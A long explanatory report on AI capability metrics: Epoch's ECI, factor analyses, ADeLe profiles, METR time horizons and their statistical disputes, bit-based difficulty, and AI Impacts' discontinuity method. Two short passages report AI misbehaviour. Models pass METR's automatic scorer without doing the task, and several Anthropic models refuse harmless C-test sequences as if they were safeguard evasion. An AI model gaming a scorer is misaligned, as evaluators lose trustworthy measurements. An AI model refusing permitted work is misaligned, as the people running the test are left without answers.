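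A model that scores high on this component is good at agentic tasks, which take many steps and require tools, but weaker at vision and advanced mathematics than its general level would suggest. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, hence the name "Claudiness". The five lowest were all from OpenAI, including GPT-5. Epoch AI links the pattern to Anthropic's focus on agentic coding, although SWE-bench Verified, the best-known coding benchmark in the data, does not have one of the largest weights.

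The residuals of the ECI equation, which are models' actual scores minus their predicted scores, show a similar pattern. Ho and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, while Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash scored lower. On GeoBench, which tests models on images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. Ho and colleagues call this weak evidence that Anthropic and Google optimise for different things.

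Both findings come from Epoch AI's benchmark collection, so their evidence partly overlaps. Zhu found a comparable split in the Artificial Analysis scores after correcting for release date. Office work and command-line tasks grouped on one factor, graduate-level science questions and instruction-following on a second, and hard physics problems on a third. This result is exploratory, because Zhu's rule for choosing the number of factors kept only one, and he extracted three anyway.

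Epoch AI offers two explanations for why one dimension dominates. In a "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, so raising it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers work on them all at once because customers want them all. Benchmark scores look much the same in both worlds, but in a deep world a rise in the index should carry over to tasks that no benchmark covers, and in a contingent world it should not. Epoch AI treats Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world. A better test would be a benchmark of an unusual skill that developers haven't trained for, but outsiders can't tell which skills qualify because they don't know what is in the training data.

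Component analysis also can't detect an ability that all models have or all models lack. The ADeLe Team, which developed an alternative method based on ability profiles, makes this criticism of factor analysis in general. If every model scored 0% on a navigation test, the scores wouldn't vary, so the test would add nothing to any component. If a later generation learned to navigate, a new dimension could appear even though navigation was already a separate skill.

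### A general factor and six smaller ones

Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, tested the single-number view on individual questions. They used the answers of more than 4,000 open models to six benchmarks on the Open LLM Leaderboard, run by Hugging Face. Their method, confirmatory factor analysis, starts with a proposed structure and measures how well it reproduces the correlations between answers. They compared six structures on repeated random samples of the questions. Four of them show most of the argument:

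| Structure | Misfit (RMSEA) | Prediction (AUC) |
|---|---|---|
| Six unrelated factors, one per benchmark | 0.09 | 0.95 |
| One general factor | 0.06 | 0.90 |
| One general factor and six separate ones | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| The same, but the six can correlate | 0.04 | 0.77 |

A lower misfit is better. The AUC is the chance that the fitted structure gives a randomly chosen correct answer a higher probability of success than a randomly chosen wrong one. Both answers are held out of the fit, and guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

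One general factor reproduces the correlations better than six unrelated factors, but predicts the held-out answers less well. Hardy and colleagues prefer the third structure, which has seven factors and does well on both measures. The last structure fits most closely but predicts the held-out answers much worse, which suggests that it has fitted noise.

The study therefore supports a strong general factor but weakens the claim that this factor is enough to describe a model's capability. The general factor rose reliably with model size, while the factor specific to instruction-following did not and depended mostly on how developers had tuned the model. Instruction-tuned models scored higher on that factor and lower on the one specific to MuSR, a test of reasoning about stories, although the second effect was much less reliable. Instruction tuning may thus improve one ability while weakening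 another, which a single score can't show.

The choice of measure matters most at the top of the ranking. Hardy and colleagues ranked the models by the general factor, after controlling for model size, tuning and who had submitted each model. The new ranking correlated at 0.86 with the leaderboard's, but only one model from the leaderboard's top 1% stayed in the top 1% of the new ranking. Many of the models are variants of a few base models, and the leading closed models are absent, so the exact figures may not hold for frontier models.

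None of the six structures explained all the correlations between questions. Some flexible structures still fit well when Hardy and colleagues assigned questions to benchmarks at random. Benchmark names are therefore an imperfect guide to which skills belong together, and a model's scores on each benchmark are not the same as a profile of its abilities.

### How much the extra dimensions help

The case for a single number is that it predicts most scores well. Zhu held out each of four benchmarks of professional and agentic work in turn and predicted its scores from the other eleven. A plain average of the eleven explained 77% of the variance in the held-out scores, and three factors explained 81%. The improvement was statistically clear with linear methods, but methods based on decision trees, which were less accurate overall, predicted better from the average.

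Estimating a single number also takes less data. An evaluator can place a new model on a one-dimensional scale from a handful of results, but a second dimension for agentic ability requires results on both agentic and non-agentic tasks. If a 2023 model has no agentic scores, an estimate of its agentic ability would come almost entirely from its other scores.

A single number can predict performance well on average but still be far off for unusual models. Epoch AI warns that highly specialised models may get a low ECI even if they are very capable in their field. For example, a system built only to prove theorems could transform mathematics and have little effect on the index.

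### How the measured axis turns

In the four-benchmark example, the first component gives half its total weight to coding and computer use. Suppose researchers add two more coding benchmarks, which correlate at 0.8 with the existing coding and computer-use tests and at 0.6 with the other two. The weights become 0.42 on each of the four coding and computer-use benchmarks and 0.38 each on science and mathematics. The share of the total weight on coding and computer use rises to 69%.

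Each model can be plotted as a point, with coding skill on one axis and mathematical skill on the other. The index measures progress along a line through this plot, and adding coding benchmarks turns the line towards the coding axis. The next table shows how much three kinds of improvement change the index, as a share of the change from improving by one standard deviation on every benchmark.

| Improvement of one standard deviation | Four benchmarks | Six benchmarks |
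|---|---|---|
| On every benchmark | 100% | 100% |
| On coding and computer use only | 50% | 69% |
| On science and mathematics only | 50% | 31% |

Two developers that specialise in different halves of the table advance equally fast on the first index, but on the second the coding specialist advances 2.2 times as fast as the other, although neither has changed its models. A model that improves equally at everything gets the same result on both indices.

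The same shift in weights can make steady progress appear to speed up. Suppose mathematical skill rises by 10 points a year and coding skill by 20. An index with half its weight on coding rises by 15 points a year. If the weight on coding then increases to 69%, the index rises by about 17 points a year, which is 13% faster, even though neither skill is improving any faster.

Recalculating the index for every model with the new weights would remove this bend only if the old models had scores on the new benchmarks, and many don't. Their index scores come mostly from knowledge questions and short problems, while those of recent models come increasingly from agentic tasks. The ECI links the two periods on the assumption that both kinds of benchmark measure the same ability. Lewis questions the apparent acceleration of 2024 because of benchmark endogeneity.

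Ho and colleagues dropped benchmarks at random in one of their checks, but this is a weak test of whether the mix of subjects affects the measured pace of progress, because the remaining benchmarks still shift towards newer subjects over time. A more direct test is to fit separate indices for coding, mathematics and other subjects and compare their slopes. If the slopes differ, the pace of a combined index depends partly on its mix of subjects, but if they agree, the mix doesn't matter.

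### A profile of eighteen abilities

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) replaces the single score with a profile. Its method, ADeLe, rates how much each question demands of eleven cognitive abilities, such as logical reasoning, and five fields of knowledge. It also rates two other sources of difficulty, which are how unusual the question is and how long it takes.

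A written rubric defines levels from 0 (no demand) to 5 or more on each scale, with three example questions per level. A question about where a girl will look for a marble that someone moved while she was away might get level 4 for modelling other minds and level 0 for quantitative reasoning. GPT-4o applied the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. On a sample that five people also rated, its levels had an average rank correlation of 0.86 with the human consensus.

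To find a model's ability on one scale, Zhou and colleagues select the questions where no other demand is higher than the one they want to measure. They plot the success rate at each level of that demand, fit an S-shaped curve, and take the level where the curve crosses 50% as the model's ability. For Meta's Llama-3.1-405B, this gives 4.3 for knowledge of natural science. The model got 62% of the selected questions right. Repeating the 699 hardest questions 500 times would lower that percentage to below 40%, but the ability would stay at 4.3. Adding other models wouldn't change the ability either, whereas a model's ECI can change in both cases.

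The case for a profile is that it can predict where a model will fail. In an example from Zhou and colleagues, a model has levels of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four abilities, and a question demands levels of 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model should fail because the question demands level 4 of the second ability and the model has only level 2. Comparing averages would predict success, because the model's average ability is 2.25 and the question's average demand is 1.25.

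Zhou and colleagues tested this kind of prediction on 15 models. For each one, they trained a program to predict success from a question's demand levels and how easy its answer was to guess. The average AUC was 0.84 on new questions from familiar tasks, 0.81 on tasks left out of training, and 0.75 on benchmarks left out of training. A language model trained to predict success from the question's text did equally well on familiar tasks but worse on new ones.

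A model's average accuracy is a weak baseline in this test because it gives every question the same chance of success, which makes its AUC 0.5. A single ability score combined with a good estimate of each question's difficulty should also do better than 0.5. Zhou and colleagues found that six of their scales gave comparably good predictions, so the results are stronger evidence that rating individual questions helps than that all eighteen abilities are needed.

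The ADeLe scales also have limits as measures of progress. Agreement between raters doesn't establish that the step from level 2 to level 3 is as large as the step from 4 to 5, although Zhou and colleagues describe the scales as ratio scales. Their battery had too few very hard questions to measure the best models, so ability scores above 5 are extrapolated. It covers only text, and the strongest model they tested was OpenAI's o1. The ADeLe Team has since called for new versions that keep up with more powerful models and agents.

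A profile also gives eighteen rates of progress instead of one, and combining them into a single rate for AI as a whole requires choosing weights. Suppose logical reasoning rises by a full level in a year and knowledge of natural science by a quarter of a level. The average rise is 0.63 levels with equal weights, 0.85 with four fifths of the weight on reasoning, and 0.40 with four fifths on knowledge.

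## METR's time horizon

METR's time horizon also reduces a model's capability to one number, but expresses it as the time skilled people take to complete tasks, a unit readers already know. Unlike in the ECI, AI results don't affect a task's position on the scale.

### From timed tasks to a horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the four-step method with 170 tasks. Of these, 66 are single steps that take people 1 to 30 seconds, such as identifying which of four files is a shell script. Another 97 come from HCAST, a set of software tasks that take people between one minute and 30 hours. The other 7 are eight-hour machine-learning research problems from RE-Bench.

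1. Skilled professionals attempt each task against the clock. The task's length *t* is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person takes 30 minutes and another takes 2 hours, the task counts as one hour.
2. The model attempts the same tasks, about eight times each. Every attempt counts as a success or a failure. If a task has a graded score, METR sets a pass mark that represents human performance.
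3. METR fits a logistic curve to the model's results: P(success) = σ(*α*(log *h* − log *t*)).
4. The fitted *h* is the 50% time horizon, because a task of that length makes the bracket zero and the chance of success one half. The 80% horizon is the length at which the same curve passes through 80%.

This is the ECI's equation with log *h* as the model's capability and log *t* as the difficulty. The slope *α* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. In METR's version, each model has its own slope.

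Suppose a model makes eight attempts at each of three tasks.

| Task length | Successes | Odds of success |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 6 of 8 | 3 to 1 |
| 1 hour | 4 of 8 | 1 to 1 |
| 4 hours | 2 of 8 | 1 to 3 |

Each time the task length quadruples, the odds of success fall by a factor of three, so a logistic curve fits perfectly. Its slope is 0.55 per doubling of length (half the natural logarithm of 3), and the 50% horizon is one hour. A success rate of 80% means odds of 4 to 1, which the curve reaches at about 10 minutes. Kwa and colleagues found a similar gap in real models, whose 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons.

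A model can complete tasks longer than its time horizon. The model in the example has a one-hour horizon and completes a four-hour task on a quarter of its attempts. OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of 110 minutes in the original study and completed several tasks of more than four hours. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* is therefore not quite right to describe the result as based on the longest task that a model can complete. The hours are hours of human work, and METR ignores how long the model takes. The horizon is therefore not the time a model can work without help, as Thomas Kwa, one of the method's main authors, stressed in a later note for METR (2026).

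Because METR fits a separate slope for each model, an extra success can shorten a model's time horizon. If the model in the example completes the four-hour task three times instead of twice, its 50% horizon rises from 60 to 83 minutes, but its 80% horizon falls from 10 minutes to 7. The extra success makes the curve flatter, which lowers the predicted success rate on short tasks. In the real data, Lewis found that changing all of Claude Opus 4.6's failures on short tasks to successes would lower its 50% horizon by about a quarter. A model can therefore rank below another on METR's measure despite doing at least as well on every task. This can't happen if all models share one slope and take the same tasks, because the model with more successes then always has the longer horizon.

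METR also limits the influence of groups of similar tasks by dividing each task's weight by the square root of the number of tasks in its group. Four near-copies of a task therefore count as two tasks, a compromise between counting each one fully and counting them all as one task.

### The series as it stands

The current version, introduced in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), uses 228 tasks. METR has since corrected an error in the fit. The table combines values from the original study, the January update and METR's tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

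| Model | 50% horizon | Version |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (2019) | 2 seconds | Original |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 3.5 minutes | 1.1, before correction |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (2025) | 60 minutes | 1.1, before correction |
| GPT-5 (2025) | 214 minutes | 1.1, before correction |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (2025) | 293 minutes | 1.1, corrected |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) | 719 minutes | 1.1, corrected |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version (2026) | at least 16 hours | 1.1, corrected |

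The intervals around these values are wide. In January, the estimate for Opus 4.5 was 320 minutes, and the upper end of its interval was 2.3 times as high, or about 12 hours, which is about the same as the later central estimate for Opus 4.6.

The growth trend is more certain than any single model's time horizon. Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon doubled every 207 days between 2019 and early 2025, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days. They calculated the interval from 10,000 random samples of task groups, tasks and attempts. A sample with easier tasks raises every model's horizon, so the trend line moves up without becoming much steeper.

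In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its regularisation, a penalty that keeps fitted values moderate. The mistake had inflated recent models' time horizons, and fixing it cut them by up to 20%, according to Alexander Barry's METR note *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026). Estimates for earlier models changed less. The estimate for Opus 4.5 fell 8%, from 320 to 293 minutes.

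The size of the effect depends on how far the fit has to extrapolate. Suppose a model's longest tasks take one hour and it completes 75% of them. With the slope from the example, its horizon is 4 hours. A slope 10% flatter gives 4.7 hours, because the fitted success rate falls to 50% at a longer task length. A model that completes half of its one-hour tasks has a one-hour horizon with either slope. A small error in the slope can therefore change the recent end of the trend while leaving the rest almost unchanged.

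The January update had also shifted old values. METR re-estimated the horizons of only 14 of the 33 models that had one, partly because some models were no longer available and partly because others, such as GPT-2, would have needed major changes to the software that lets them use tools. Most of the new estimates were within the old intervals. Adding a model doesn't affect the other models' horizons, which is an advantage over the ECI, but changing the tasks affects the horizon of every model that METR retests.

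### Beyond sixteen hours

METR considers time horizons above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, because only 5 of the 228 take people that long. If a model's true success rate on such tasks is 50%, the standard error of its average over five tasks is about 22 percentage points. Repeating the attempts helps little, since a model usually gets the same result on a given task each time.

The human times are least certain for the longest tasks. The suite has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only 5 of them, and the other 26 rely on estimates. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described even the expanded suite as nearly saturated.

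The original suite also had too few tasks in the middle of its range. *How to game the METR plot* counts only 14 tasks between one and four hours long, which is where the time horizons of the best 2025 models fell. The topics of these tasks are public, so a developer could raise its model's horizon, even unintentionally, by training it on a few subjects.

Cheating makes the problem worse, because a model sometimes passes the automatic scorer without doing the task, and METR has to decide how to count those runs. When METR assessed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, its estimate was 11.3 hours if they counted as failures, 71 hours if they were left out, and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest, a difference of about four and a half doublings, or two and a half years of progress at the original pace.

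Barry pointed out in a forum comment that METR tested an early version of Mythos Preview that seems to have been notably less capable than the one Anthropic launched in April. METR's value is a lower bound for that early version, so it is weak evidence of where the trend has gone since.

*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* gives a newer estimate, from tests in which Astra had to answer without first writing out its reasoning. Its 50% horizon was between 8 minutes and an hour, and probably 15 to 40 minutes. Astra came close to saturating that set of tasks too. The figure isn't comparable with METR's estimates of many hours for weaker models, because the tests measure how much a model can work out without writing.

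### A flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes

METR's formula assumes that a task gets harder for AI by the same amount each time its human length doubles. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this assumption on the 228 tasks and 26 AI models. They replaced log *t* with a curve *f*(log *t*) that can rise quickly in some places and slowly in others, as long as it never falls. The log-odds of success are then

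*α_j* − *β f*(log₂ *t*),

where *α_j* is the ability of model *j*, and *f* and the slope *β* are the same for every model. If *f* is a straight line, this is METR's formula with a shared slope.

They found that *f* is close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a half-hour task is hardly more difficult for AI than a two-minute one. Raising a model's horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and cover the same distance on METR's chart.

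The time horizon can make a small improvement look large. Suppose models' log-odds of success are only 0.2 lower on half-hour tasks than on two-minute tasks. A model that completes half of the two-minute tasks has a two-minute horizon. If it improves until it completes 55% of them, it will also complete half of the half-hour tasks, and its horizon will be 30 minutes, 15 times as long as before.

Nguyen and Fithian fitted two versions of the curve. The simpler one only adds *f* to the logistic formula. The fuller one also lets each task's difficulty vary around the curve and allows related tasks to be harder or easier together. It accounts for the tendency of repeated attempts at a task to end the same way. If all attempts were independent, about 60% of the sets of repeated attempts would be all successes or all failures, but in the data 83% are. Eight passes out of eight on one task therefore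 provide much less information than eight independent passes would.

To compare the versions, Nguyen and Fithian divided the 79 groups of related tasks into five parts, predicted the results in each part from a fit to the other four, and scored the predictions on 12 measures. METR's original formula did worse than the shared-slope version on 11 of the 12 measures, so they used the shared-slope version as their baseline. Barry had already found that a shared slope predicts better. Both new versions had better average scores than the baseline on all 12 measures.

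The new curve's advantage comes mainly from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, most of them from the GPT-4 era. Nguyen and Fithian's estimates for these models differ substantially from METR's, and some fall outside METR's 95% intervals. They publish the new horizons only as points on a chart. For the strongest models, the old and new curves nearly coincide, so the study barely changes the most quoted figures. For most individual models, the intervals are too wide to show which curve predicts better, so the case for the new curve depends on the combined data.

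The study questions whether equal steps along the straight trend line on METR's logarithmic chart represent equal gains. It doesn't dispute that the horizon has grown exponentially. Neither METR nor Nguyen and Fithian use release dates in the fit, so the straight trend comes from the data rather than from an assumption.

#### Ability or horizon?

Nguyen and Fithian also plotted the abilities *α_j* without converting them to minutes. After they stretched and shifted the scale to fit METR's chart, the abilities almost matched METR's horizons on a log scale, with an R² of 0.996. This match is visibly closer than the one between METR's horizons and Nguyen and Fithian's own horizons.

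METR's straight-line formula uses a model's results on every task, so a range of task lengths over which difficulty doesn't rise has only a limited effect on the fitted value. That value is a good summary of the model's overall performance, but if difficulty doesn't rise steadily with human time, it isn't exactly the length of task that the model completes half the time. METR's chart may therefore measure ability better than it measures time horizons. If so, equal distances on its vertical axis represent fairly consistent differences in log-odds, but the labels in minutes are wrong in places.

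#### What has to be true of the ruler

Nguyen and Fithian ask five things of any scale that expresses AI ability in an outside unit such as human time:

- the tasks resemble the work that people care about;
- one number for ability and one for difficulty describe the results well;
- the outside unit has a consistent meaning, and researchers can measure it accurately;
- the unit predicts which tasks are hard for AI;
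- equal steps in the unit mean equal steps in difficulty.

They assume the first three and test the other two. On METR's tasks, the time a task takes humans predicts its difficulty well overall but poorly between 2 and 30 minutes, which is also why steps in that range don't match steps elsewhere.

Human time predicts AI success less well in some other fields. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to areas such as self-driving and computer use, often with less detailed data. According to Nguyen and Fithian, that work found only a weak relationship between human time and AI success on video-understanding tasks. They also cite a study by Mertens and colleagues that found a weak relationship across a broad range of economically relevant work. A horizon in hours means little in such a field, even if some other measure of difficulty predicts AI success.

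Human time also depends on who does the task. Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as METR's engineers to make changes to METR's code. The success rates of AI models fitted the contractors' times. If contractors always took ten times as long, using the engineers' times would divide every horizon by ten and leave the doubling time unchanged. But if experience speeds people up by a larger factor on long tasks than on short ones, the choice of people also changes the doubling time.

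#### The trouble with 80%

Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, argues that METR's 80% horizons are off by an order of magnitude. The dispute is about how to treat tasks that take people equally long but differ in difficulty for AI. Moss averages success over all tasks of a given length, which he calls the "marginal" approach, rather than calculating success on a typical task of that length. A statistician who works with METR agreed with him in a comment.

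Whether a time horizon is defined for a typical task or a random task of the same length matters little at 50% success but a lot at 80%. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of completing a typical one-hour task, and that half of one-hour tasks are easier than the typical one by 2 in log-odds and half are harder by the same amount. The model succeeds on 97% of the easier tasks and 35% of the harder ones, an average of 66%. One hour is therefore its 80% horizon for a typical task, but not for a random task of that length. If the model instead has a 50% chance on a typical task, it succeeds on 88% of the easier tasks and 12% of the harder ones, and the average is still 50%.

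Nguyen and Fithian's fuller version also averages over the spread in difficulty. Businesses would often prefer an 80% horizon to a 50% one, because a tool that fails half the time is hard to use. But the 80% figure depends more on assumptions about the spread in difficulty. According to a separate comment under Moss's post, estimates of 80% horizons depend largely on prior assumptions. In a note, Kwa warns more generally that many people overstate the precision of METR's estimates.

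### Hours or doublings

METR usually plots time horizons on a logarithmic axis, where the trend is roughly a straight line. On a linear axis, the same data form a curve that is nearly flat for years and then rises steeply. Capability growth therefore looks explosive to people who treat capability as proportional to the horizon, and steadier to those who treat it as proportional to the horizon's logarithm.

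Lewis shows what follows from treating time horizon as a linear measure of capability. Opus 4.5 has a horizon of 293 minutes and Opus 4.6 has one of 719, so the 426-minute step between them would be a larger advance than everything from the beginning of computing to Opus 4.5. Hardly anyone who used both models would agree. Multiplying every horizon by a constant, or subtracting the same amount from each, doesn't change this result, because the last step is still larger than all the earlier ones combined. Measured in doublings, the step is about 1.3, compared with 13 from GPT-2 to Opus 4.5.

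He also compared each model's horizon with the share of tasks it completes. The horizon doubles for about every 6 percentage points gained in that share, so steady gains in the share appear as exponential growth in the horizon.

This relationship is weaker evidence about the right scale than it seems, because it follows largely from how METR spaced its tasks. Their lengths run from 1 second to 30 hours, which is 16.7 doublings. If the tasks were spread evenly across those doublings, each doubling of the horizon would bring another 6% of them within reach. If they were spread evenly in hours instead, most would be long, and the raw score would rise roughly in proportion to the horizon in hours. The raw score depends on the same choice of tasks, so it can't serve as an independent check.

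Lewis explains the horizon's exponential growth by proposing that human completion time grows exponentially as tasks get harder. In studies of people, the logarithms of test-takers' completion times roughly follow a bell curve, and differences in ability multiply the time instead of adding to it. A mathematician might solve in an hour a problem that takes a student a month of study, but few people would call the mathematician hundreds of times as capable. If Lewis is right, the logarithm of the horizon is a better measure of ability than the horizon itself, and a task's length depends on who does it.

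The best reply is that employers pay for labour by the hour. A model that completes a two-day task saves twice as many hours as one that completes a one-day task, however much the two differ in intelligence. Hours have a true zero and equal units, so for this purpose "twice as long" can be taken literally. Lewis grants that this is reasonable but doubts that the horizon tracks economic value closely. In METR's studies of software engineers, the estimated effect of AI on productivity ranged from a 20% loss to a 20% gain, with many caveats, while the horizon rose from about one hour to five.

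One practical reason for the gap is that a model with an eight-hour horizon fails half of the eight-hour tasks, and someone has to check which ones it failed. Kwa and colleagues also found that models do worse on "messier" tasks of the same length, such as those with limited resources or a changing environment, although progress over time was similar on messy and tidy tasks.

Nguyen and Fithian's findings favour measuring capability in doublings of the time horizon rather than in hours. Except between 2 and 30 minutes, each doubling of the time a task takes humans lowers the log-odds of AI success by about the same amount. The logarithmic axis can therefore be interpreted in terms of success rates. Hours are better for measuring the amount of work in a completed task.

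### From ECI units to hours

The ECI and the time horizon can be converted into each other. Ho and colleagues fitted a straight line between capability *C* and the logarithm of METR's horizon, using about 60% of the models that had both and keeping the rest to check the result. The conversion, in minutes, is

horizon = exp(3.69*C* − 4.58).

GPT-4's capability of 1.60 gives a horizon of 3.8 minutes, close to the 3.5 minutes METR measured in January. GPT-5's capability of 2.65 gives 181 minutes, compared with METR's 214. Each additional unit of capability multiplies the horizon by 40, so the horizon doubles every 0.19 units.

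Capability predicts the logarithm of the horizon well, with an R² of 0.85. Most single benchmarks do worse, with a median R² of 0.62 among the 18 that have enough data. FrontierMath reaches 0.97, but with only about ten models, which makes a high value much easier to get by chance.

The conversion also turns the ECI's pace into a doubling time for the horizon. At 0.55 units a year, the natural logarithm of the horizon rises by 3.69 × 0.55 = 2.03 a year, so the horizon grows 7.6-fold annually and doubles every ln 2/2.03 years, or 4.1 months. The paper's main text gives around 5 months, although its footnote gives about 4. The interval of 0.45 to 0.67 units a year corresponds to doubling times of 5.0 to 3.4 months, so 5 months is at the slow end of the range. The range would be wider if it included the uncertainty in the conversion.

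The conversion shows that the straight line on the ECI chart and the exponential curve in hours are largely the same trend on different axes, so choosing between them can't settle whether AI progress is linear or exponential. A straight line between the two measures also doesn't prove that either is linear in capability. Both use logistic curves and give higher values to models that pass more tests, so they could share the same distortion.

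### Difficulty in bits

Human time can't measure the difficulty of tasks that take too long to test on people or that nobody can do. *Artificiality's First Exam* (Hernández-Orallo, 2026) proposes measuring difficulty in bits of information instead. Its test, C-test ONE, builds on one that Hernández-Orallo and Neus Minaya-Collado developed in the 1990s.

Each item is a sequence that the model has to continue. For example, H, H, L, B, B, C, N, O, F, N consists of the first letters of the chemical elements in order. The difficulty of an item is the cost of the cheapest hint that lets a small language model, the reference model, continue the sequence correctly:

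*Kt* = min over hints *p* of [−log₂ P(*p* | sequence so far) + log₂ *τ*].

P is the probability that the reference model assigns to the hint given the beginning of the sequence. A surprising hint adds more to the difficulty than an obvious one. *τ* is the number of tokens, or pieces of text, that the model needs to work out the answer. If the best hint has a probability of one in a million and the model then needs 1,024 tokens, the difficulty is about 20 + 10 = 30 bits. A sequence that the model can continue in 256 tokens with no hint has a difficulty of 8 bits.

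The formula comes from the computer scientist Leonid Levin's work on searching for solutions. A search that tries likely hints first would need roughly 2^*Kt* steps to find the answer, so each extra bit doubles the number of steps. A weak model can set hard questions because it only has to follow a rule it is given, whereas the model taking the test has to find the rule.

Another language model, Gemini 3.6 Flash, wrote the items and looked for hints. Hernández-Orallo then discarded items if their rule gave inconsistent results or if a rival rule of similar complexity predicted a different continuation. Of 151 items, 107 had a consistent rule, 71 of those had no such rival, and 51 of those also had a hint that worked for the main reference model, Qwen3-14B.

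Twelve models each had three attempts to give the next five terms of a sequence without a mistake. Success fell as difficulty rose, with a rank correlation of −0.79. The length in characters of the simplest rule found without showing the model the sequence had a correlation of −0.70 with success, so the theory is somewhat more accurate than this very simple measure.

A model's ability is the difficulty at which its fitted success curve crosses 50%, as with the time horizon. GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate falls from two thirds at 129 bits to one third at 190 bits, which puts its ability at about 160 bits. Claude Haiku 4.5's ability is about 87 bits. For the ten models that also have an ECI score, the rank correlation between ability and ECI is 0.76.

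Hernández-Orallo claims that bits form a ratio scale, and he tested this with two other reference models. If the claim is right, changing the reference model should multiply all abilities by a constant, as when converting kelvin to another absolute temperature scale. Abilities under the weaker Qwen3-8B were about 1.46 times those under Qwen3-14B, and a line through zero fitted almost as well as one with a free intercept. He calls this only an empirical check.

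The check supports a common zero, but it can't establish that the intervals are right. If one set of abilities is 1.46 times another, their squares also differ by a constant factor, 2.13. The squares would pass the same test but show a very different pace of progress. Levin's formula makes the bits equal units because each bit doubles the search. Sol's lead of 73 bits over Haiku would correspond to about 10²² times as much searching. No model does that much extra work, so the bits describe how much searching an idealised search would need rather than what the models do.

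The test avoids one weakness of the other measures, because Hernández-Orallo can calculate an item's difficulty before any leading model has solved it. Unlike in the ECI, new AI results don't change the difficulty, and nobody has to spend weeks being timed. But the current set of items is small, with only ten above 190 bits, and covers only English sequences, mostly about Western culture. Several Anthropic models also refused some items, probably because the sequences looked like attempts to get around their safeguards. Hernández-Orallo let substitute models answer these, and substitutes gave about two fifths of the answers credited to Claude Fable 5.1. The difficulties are also upper limits, because nobody can be sure of having found the hint that requires the fewest bits. If somebody finds one that requires fewer, the item's difficulty falls.

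## Converting a gain into years of progress or into money

Calendar time, like hours of human work and bits of search, is a unit from outside the benchmarks that can measure a gain. If a technology has improved at a steady rate, the size of a new advance is the number of years it would have taken at that rate. *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), a long-running study by the AI-futures research group AI Impacts, uses this unit to look for abrupt advances in the history of technology.

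### Years ahead of the trend

The size of a jump in years is

jump = (new value − last value) / (earlier gain per year) − (years since the last value).

In the example from AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, a technology stands at 600 units and has been gaining 2 units a year. Five years later, a new development takes it to 800. The gain of 200 units equals 100 years of progress at the old rate, and 5 years have passed, so the jump is 95 years.

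This calculation assumes a linear trend. A gain of 2 units a year at a level of 600 is also growth of a third of a percent a year. If that percentage stays constant instead of the yearly gain in units, getting from 600 to 800 takes ln(800/600)/ln(1 + 1/300) = 86.4 years, and the jump is about 81 years.

The assumed shape of the trend matters more for bigger jumps. According to *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020), explosives went from half as powerful as the same weight of TNT to twice as powerful over about a thousand years. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. Based on these round figures, reaching that power would have taken about 5,600 years of exponential growth or about 3 million years of linear growth. The project's own estimate of the jump is around 7,000 years of progress.

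AI Impacts normally treats a trend as linear or exponential, and favours exponential when in doubt. This can create jumps that another curve would remove. The *Great Eastern*, a steamship of the 1850s that weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, was around 400 years ahead of an exponential trend based on British warships. But the warships' growth was closer to a hyperbola, a curve that goes to infinity at a finite date, and the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years ahead of that trend.

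### Ten large jumps in 38 trends

The project covered 38 trends, although Grace's post also gives the number as 37. Ten events clearly put a trend more than a century ahead, including the Pyramid of Djoser in Egypt, the first transatlantic telegraph cable and nuclear weapons. Another five clearly produced jumps of 10 to 100 years. A further 48 events were also at least ten years ahead of the best-guess trend, but the earlier data were too noisy, short or patchy to make that surprising.

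AI Impacts calls a jump "robust" if it clearly departs from an established trend. A researcher judged this for each jump without a statistical test, and Grace expects that more work might change the list of ten events by one or two.

Twelve of the 38 trends (32%) had at least one large robust jump. AI Impacts treats this share as a loose upper bound for similar trends. The share is not an estimate of how common jumps are in technology generally, because AI Impacts looked for abrupt cases by asking for suggestions online, offering a bounty for them and searching for images of abrupt graphs.

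Two of the trends concern AI, and neither had a jump of ten years or more. One is the Elo rating of the best chess program from 1984 to 2018. Grace remarks that it rose so smoothly that a point four years ahead of the trend in 2008 stands out. The other is the error rate in the ImageNet competition, where the neural network AlexNet was a few years ahead of the trend in 2012. AI Impacts checked AlexNet on three scales (the error rate, its logarithm and its inverse) and found no ten-year jump on any.

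Ten years is too high a threshold for AI, though. The trend before AlexNet was only two years long, so a lead of a few years was a big advance by the standards of the field. On the ECI, ten years of progress at the recent pace would be 140 points, more than three times the rise from GPT-4 to GPT-6 Astra.

Some of the historical jumps also depend heavily on the choice of metric. The first telegraph cable was a jump of 2,085 years for sending 140 characters across the Atlantic. But it took 16 hours to transmit 98 words, so a ship was faster for messages longer than about 1,400 words.

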